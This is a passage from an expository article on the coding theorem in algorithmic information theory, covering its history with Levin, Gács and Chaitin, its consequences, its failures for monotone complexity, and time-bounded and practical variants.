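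Levin cited Gács (1974), *On the symmetry of algorithmic information*. Gács had read the 1970 survey in Hungary, begun corresponding with Levin and spent the academic year 1972–73 working with him in Moscow. His article also states the equality without proof, and it credits the idea of prefix complexity to Levin. It is therefore a second early record of Levin's theory rather than an independent discovery.

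Chaitin developed his version in 1974 while visiting IBM's Watson laboratory in New York State. The three articles reached their journals within about four months of each other.

| Article | Received | Published | Length | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin | 9 January 1974 | 1974 | 6 pages | 1976 |
| Gács | 9 April 1974 | 1974 | 3 pages | 1975 |
| Chaitin | April 1974 | July 1975 | 12 pages | 1975 (original) |

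Chaitin presented his results at a conference in October 1974 and revised the article in December, before either of the Russian articles was available in English. His bibliography includes the 1970 survey but not the 1974 articles. In a short review of the literature in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), Levin writes that Chaitin independently found a number of the results that Kolmogorov, Gács and Levin himself had published.

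Drawing on communication theory, Chaitin thought of a computer as the decoder at the receiving end of a channel, with programs as codewords. The decoder must detect where each message ends, so he required programs to be self-delimiting. In Levin's version of this requirement, every extension of a program that outputs x also outputs x, whereas in Chaitin's the extensions output nothing. The two versions give the same complexity up to a constant.

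Chaitin writes H(s) for the prefix complexity of a string s and P(s) for its algorithmic probability, which is Q in today's notation. His Theorem 3.5 states that

H(s) = −log₂ P(s) + O(1),

and he proves it in full with the method of requests described in the previous section.

By the theorem, P(s) is also at least a constant times the probability that any other self-delimiting computer outputs s. Chaitin points out that this doesn't follow immediately from his definition of a universal computer. The definition only guarantees that for each program on another computer, some program on the universal one has the same output and is at most a fixed number of bits longer. A million programs on the other computer could all correspond to the same program on the universal one, so the universal computer might output s with a much lower probability. The coding theorem limits this loss to a constant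 factor, because a string with many programs must also have a short one.

Chaitin doesn't mention m or semimeasures, so his theorem covers only two of the three quantities in the modern statement, although his method also works for m.

Chaitin credits Pippenger with part of the proof and also recommends D. G. Willis's article *Computational complexity and probability constructions*, which appeared in April 1970, several months before Zvonkin and Levin's survey. He writes that, in retrospect, Willis was clearly aware of some of the basic ideas but developed them in a different direction. Chaitin doesn't specify which ideas.

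### Why the theorem carries Levin's name

Levin's claim to the theorem rests on the universal semimeasure and the first printed statement of the equality. Chaitin published the first proof. Levin may well have had a proof by January 1974, since he cited an unpublished paper for the details, but readers of his article couldn't check it.

Later authors have mostly named the theorem after Levin. Vitányi, for example, calls it "the Coding Theorem of L.A. Levin". Levin labels it "Coding" in his 1984 paper. He defines K(x) as the negative logarithm of m(x), rounded to an integer, and proves in a few lines that some self-delimiting program for x has this length, up to a constant. His proof places intervals side by side, like the simpler proof in the previous section. He also traces the universal measure back to the 1970 survey, although the survey gives the form for sequences and only hints at the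 discrete form.

Two related terms include the names of the other two founders, Chaitin and Solomonoff. The main tool of the proof is called the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, and some authors call m the Solomonoff–Levin distribution.

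## What follows from the theorem, and where similar equalities fail

Chaitin's 1975 article also derives some of the theorem's first consequences. In two of them, a fact about the total probability of a string implies a fact about the lengths of individual programs.

### How many programs come close to the shortest

Suppose x has N programs that are at most n bits longer than its shortest one. Each contributes at least 2^−(K(x)+n) to the algorithmic probability, so Q(x) ≥ N · 2^−(K(x)+n). By the coding theorem, Q(x) ≤ c · 2^−K(x), and therefore

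N ≤ c · 2^n.

This is Chaitin's bound of 2^(n+O(1)). For n = 0, it means that a string of any length has at most c shortest programs, where c is the same for all strings.

The bound can't be improved by much. Padding a shortest program with k ignored bits, as in the first section, gives 2^k programs for x. The instruction to ignore them takes about 2 log₂ k bits, so at least 2^n/n² programs, up to a constant factor, are at most n bits longer than the shortest.

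If U has run on coin tosses and printed x, the probability that it ran a particular program p for x is 2^−|p|/Q(x). Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses the coding theorem to show that this is 2^(K(x)−|p|), up to a constant factor. So the probability of a shortest program is at least some positive constant that doesn't depend on x, and a program 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. But there may be close to a million programs of that length for x, so we can't conclude that a short program probably produced it.

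### The complexity of a pair

Let K(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y, and let K(y | z) be the length of the shortest program for y when the machine also receives z. We write x* for a shortest program for x. The second consequence, known as the symmetry of information, is

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1).

One direction of this equality is easy to prove. Because x* marks its own end, a machine can read it, compute x, and then read a second program that produces y from x*. So the left side is at most the right side, up to a constant.

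For the other half, we need to turn a program for the pair into a program for y that is K(x) bits shorter. Chaitin does this with requests, as in the proof of the coding theorem. We can't simply cut K(x) bits off the program for the pair, because no part of it has to be a program for x. The decoder receives x*, so it knows both x and K(x), which is the length of x*. It runs all programs of U, and whenever a program p outputs a pair whose first member is x, it requests a program of length |p| − K(x) + c for the second member.

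The requests fit if their Kraft sum is at most 1. This sum is 2^(K(x)−c) times the total weight of all programs for pairs that begin with x. As a function of x, the total weight is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is at most a constant times m(x). By the coding theorem, the total weight is then at most a constant times 2^−K(x), so a large enough c makes the Kraft sum at most 1. Without the theorem, we couldn't rule out a total weight far above 2^−K(x), in which case the requests wouldn't fit.

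For example, let K(x) = 100, K(y) = 90 and K(x, y) = 160. Ignoring constants, the shortest program for y given x* has 60 bits, and the shortest program for x given y* has 70 bits. The saving is 30 bits in both cases. In general, it is K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), which doesn't depend on the order of the two strings.

### Why the string itself is not enough

The formula fails if the machine receives x instead of x*, because x*, a shortest program for x, also provides its own length, K(x). Conversely, given x and K(x), a machine can find a shortest program for x by running all programs of length K(x) until one outputs x. So x* is equivalent to the pair of x and K(x). Gács's 1974 article already gave the symmetry of information in this form, with x and K(x) as the condition.

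Chaitin shows the problem with conditioning on x alone by taking y to be the number K(x), written as a string. A shortest program for x also yields K(x), so K(x, y) = K(x) + O(1). If the formula held with x as the condition, K(K(x) | x) would have to be bounded, so a fixed number of extra bits would always be enough to calculate K(x) from x.

Chaitin shows that no constant bounds K(K(x) | x) for every x. Suppose some constant b did, so that K(K(x) | x) < b for every x. Given x, an algorithm could list all numbers k that have a program shorter than b bits given x and for which x has a program of at most k bits. There are fewer than 2^b such numbers, and K(x) is the smallest. The algorithm has no direct test for whether its list is complete, but let s be the largest list size that occurs for infinitely many strings. Only finitely many strings have longer lists, and the algorithm can skip them.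 For any other string, a list that reaches s numbers is complete, and its smallest entry is K(x). The algorithm would then compute K for infinitely many strings, which Berry's paradox also rules out.

In his 1974 article, Gács also showed that for every length n, there are strings for which the error is about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits when n is a million. It can't be much larger, because K(x) is at most slightly more than n, and writing down such a number takes only about log₂ n bits.

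### Two definitions of conditional probability

A conditional coding theorem would equate K(x | y) with the negative logarithm of a conditional probability m(x | y). Vitányi showed that whether it holds depends on how we define m(x | y).

The definition that works treats each condition y separately. Consider all lower semicomputable functions of x and y whose total over x is at most 1 for every y. One of them is at least a constant times every other, with a constant that depends on neither x nor y. If we take this function as m(x | y), then

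K(x | y) = −log₂ m(x | y) + O(1).

The proof is the same as for the unconditional theorem, except that y is on an extra tape. When repairing the list of candidate functions, the algorithm checks the total separately for each y. A single decoder then works for every y, so the constant does not depend on y.

The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio, here the joint probability m(x, y) divided by the sum of m(z, y) over all z. This sum equals m(y) up to a constant factor. Applying the coding theorem to both parts of the ratio gives a negative logarithm of K(x, y) − K(y), up to an additive constant. By the symmetry of information, this is K(x | y*) rather than K(x | y).

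In the example above, where x is the number K(y), the ratio stays above a fixed positive constant, but 2^−K(x | y) can be as small as roughly 1/|y|. For a y of a million bits, the ratio and 2^−K(x | y) can differ by a factor of about a million. Vitányi's theorem states an error of O(|y|) bits, but the proof supports the smaller term O(log |y|), which agrees with this example.

Vitányi leaves open whether the ratio is lower semicomputable. The example implies that it isn't, because otherwise the universal m(x | y) would be at least a constant times the ratio, and K(K(y) | y) would be bounded.

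### Output that appears bit by bit

For sequences, the analogue of the coding theorem would equate M(x) with 2^−Km(x). Here M(x) is the probability that a universal machine that prints bit by bit produces an output beginning with x, and Km(x), the monotone complexity, is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x.

A program of length Km(x) comes up with probability 2^−Km(x), so M(x) is at least that large. Levin conjectured that the two agree up to a constant factor, as in the discrete case. Gács refuted the conjecture in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983).

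The discrete proof fails for M and Km because a string shares programs with its prefixes. A program that prints 00 or 01 has also printed 0, so the space set aside for 0 must contain the spaces for 00 and 01. M(x) corresponds to the total length of the space for x, but Km(x) depends on the longest single binary interval in it. In the discrete proof, we could give a string a new, longer interval anywhere in the free space, and its abandoned intervals together never took up more room than the new one, but in a tree of strings the abandoned space can accumulate from level to level.

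Gács's argument amounts to a game. One player, the client, requests space for strings and can increase the requests later. The other, the server, must give each string a single interval as long as its request. The client starts with many strings x and requests an interval of length ε/2 for the extension x0 of each. Each new interval has another of length ε/2 next to it, and the server has two options.

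- If the server keeps the neighbouring interval free for x, the client requests nothing more for x. The server has tied up a length of ε for a request of ε/2.
- If the server gives the neighbouring interval to another string, the client requests ε/2 for x1. Now x needs ε in one piece, and the old interval has no room to grow. The server must find a new interval of length ε, and has spent 3ε/2 on a request of ε.

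Either way, the server uses at least 3/2 times the requested space. A fixed factor like this would not break the equality. But instead of requesting ε/2 at once, the client can play the same game among longer extensions of x until the requests there add up to that amount. The server already uses more space than requested to meet these requests, and the choice about the neighbouring space makes it use still more. By repeating this over enough levels, the client can make the factor arbitrarily large.

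Gács's strategy needs trees with an enormous number of branches, so the gap that he proved between Km(x) and −log₂ M(x) grows extremely slowly, like an inverse of the Ackermann function. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, found a strategy for much smaller trees. It follows that for infinitely many lengths n, the gap for some n-bit string is at least

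log₂ log₂ n − O(log log log n).

The best known upper bound is O(log n), from the 1970 argument based on numbering the branches of a growing tree. The worst-case ratio of M(x) to 2^−Km(x) for n-bit strings therefore lies between roughly log n and a fixed power of n. Even the lower bound grows without limit, but slowly, since log₂ log₂ n reaches 10 only at n = 2^1024.

The equality still holds when the server can assign intervals to all strings in advance. An algorithm can do this for any measure whose probabilities it can compute, so Km(x) is at most the negative logarithm of the probability of x plus a constant. The equality also holds for a computable list of strings, such as 1, 01, 001, …, none of which is a prefix of another. The tree structure doesn't matter there, so K, Km and −log₂ M agree up to a constant.

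### Programs that have to be fast

The short program built in the proof of the coding theorem can be extremely slow. For cryptography and the study of algorithms, researchers want short programs that are also fast. They assume that x comes from an efficient sampler, a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time and outputs the n-bit string x with probability at least δ. Ideally, x would then have a fast program of about log₂(1/δ) bits.

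Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022), in *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved two results of this kind. The first uses a measure called rKt, which allows randomised programs that output x with probability at least 2/3. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so doubling the time costs as much as one more bit. They showed that

rKt(x) ≤ 2 log₂(1/δ) + O(log n + (log log(1/δ))²).

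The factor of 2 comes from how the program finds x. It runs the sampler about 1/δ times, which produces a list that very probably contains x, then uses a fingerprint of about log₂(1/δ) bits to pick x out of the list. For δ = 2^−100, the fingerprint has about 100 bits, and the 2^100 runs add another 100 to the complexity. A randomised algorithm can find the fingerprint in polynomial time, which is much easier than decoding it.

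Lu and colleagues also give evidence that no efficient method of finding such descriptions can improve on the factor of 2. They assume that some pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, is so secure that no attack is much faster than trying every seed. A better method would distinguish the generator's outputs from truly random strings, because it would find descriptions with unusually low rKt only for the generator's outputs. Under another unproved assumption, descriptions with rKt(x) ≤ log₂(1/δ) + O(log n) exist, but the proof doesn't provide an efficient way to find them.

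Their second result avoids the factor of 2 by making random bits free. The measure pK^t(x) is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all random strings w, some program of k bits that can read w outputs x within time t. If the sampler runs in time T(n), then for some t polynomial in T(n),

pK^t(x) ≤ log₂(1/δ) + O(log T(n)).

For a polynomial-time sampler, the loss is only O(log n). At least a fraction δ of the sampler's possible coin-toss sequences lead to x. A pseudorandom generator uses the string w to produce a list of somewhat more than 1/δ sequences, since the list would be far too long to write out in full. One of these sequences probably leads to x. The program only has to contain that sequence's position in the list, and decoding takes a single run of the sampler.

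Lu and colleagues use this bound to characterize the problems that are easy on average. A problem is solvable in polynomial time on average for every efficient sampler exactly when, for every polynomial p, some algorithm solves it in time 2^O(pK^p(x) − K(x) + b log |x|), where b is a constant depending on p. The algorithm can therefore be slow only on inputs whose fast descriptions are much longer than their shortest descriptions.

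Both measures allow randomness in decoding. For Kt, the deterministic counterpart of rKt, even a much weaker coding theorem would settle a major question about computation, as Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2026) show in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds*. Their weak version requires only that, for every ε > 0 and every efficient sampler, there are infinitely many n for which every possible output x satisfies

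Kt(x) ≤ (n/δ)^ε,

where δ is now the exact probability of x. This holds if and only if EXP ≠ BPP, meaning that some problem solvable in exponential time has no efficient randomised algorithm. The article treats this inequality as unproved.

EXP ≠ BPP is also equivalent to a requirement that looks almost trivial. If a sampler outputs one particular n-bit string xₙ with probability at least 1 − n^−c, for a suitable constant c, then for infinitely many n, xₙ must have a deterministic description shorter than n by more than any constant multiple of log n.

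In September 2026, *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* extended the coding theorem to quantum samplers. The descriptions have optimal length, but the decoding time still depends on δ. It remains a conjecture that polynomial time independent of δ is enough. The method that uses a list of coin tosses doesn't work here, because a quantum sampler's randomness comes from measurements, not from a sequence of bits that a program could point to.

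### Estimating the complexity of short strings

The Coding Theorem Method is a way to estimate K in practice. *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015) rewrites the theorem as a formula for K(x) and approximates m(x) by the fraction of small halting machines that output x. There are 18^8, or about 11 billion, Turing machines with four states and two symbols. Those that halt on a blank tape do so within 107 steps, so a computer can run them all and count their outputs. If one in 1,000 of the halting machines outputs x, the estimated complexity is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The method is meant for strings of perhaps a dozen bits, for which ordinary compression programs are useless because their overhead is longer than the string.

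Vitányi's objection from the section on the proof is serious here, because the theorem's unknown constant can be far larger than any difference between the estimates for two 12-bit strings.

Proponents of the method reply that every estimate of K, including those from compression programs, has an unknown constant. They also argue that the constant matters less in practice than in theory, because different kinds of small machines give similar rankings of short strings. This agreement is some evidence that the rankings aren't peculiar to one machine model, but it doesn't bound the constant, since small machines of different kinds may produce the same strings most often for reasons that don't apply to U. The frequencies are a well-defined measure of how easily small machines produce a string, but the coding theorem doesn't justify reading them as values of K.

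Some recent expositions study the theorem to understand simplicity bias in machine learning, the tendency of trained models to learn simple patterns over complex ones. The theorem is about random programs on a universal machine and doesn't by itself show that neural networks have this bias.
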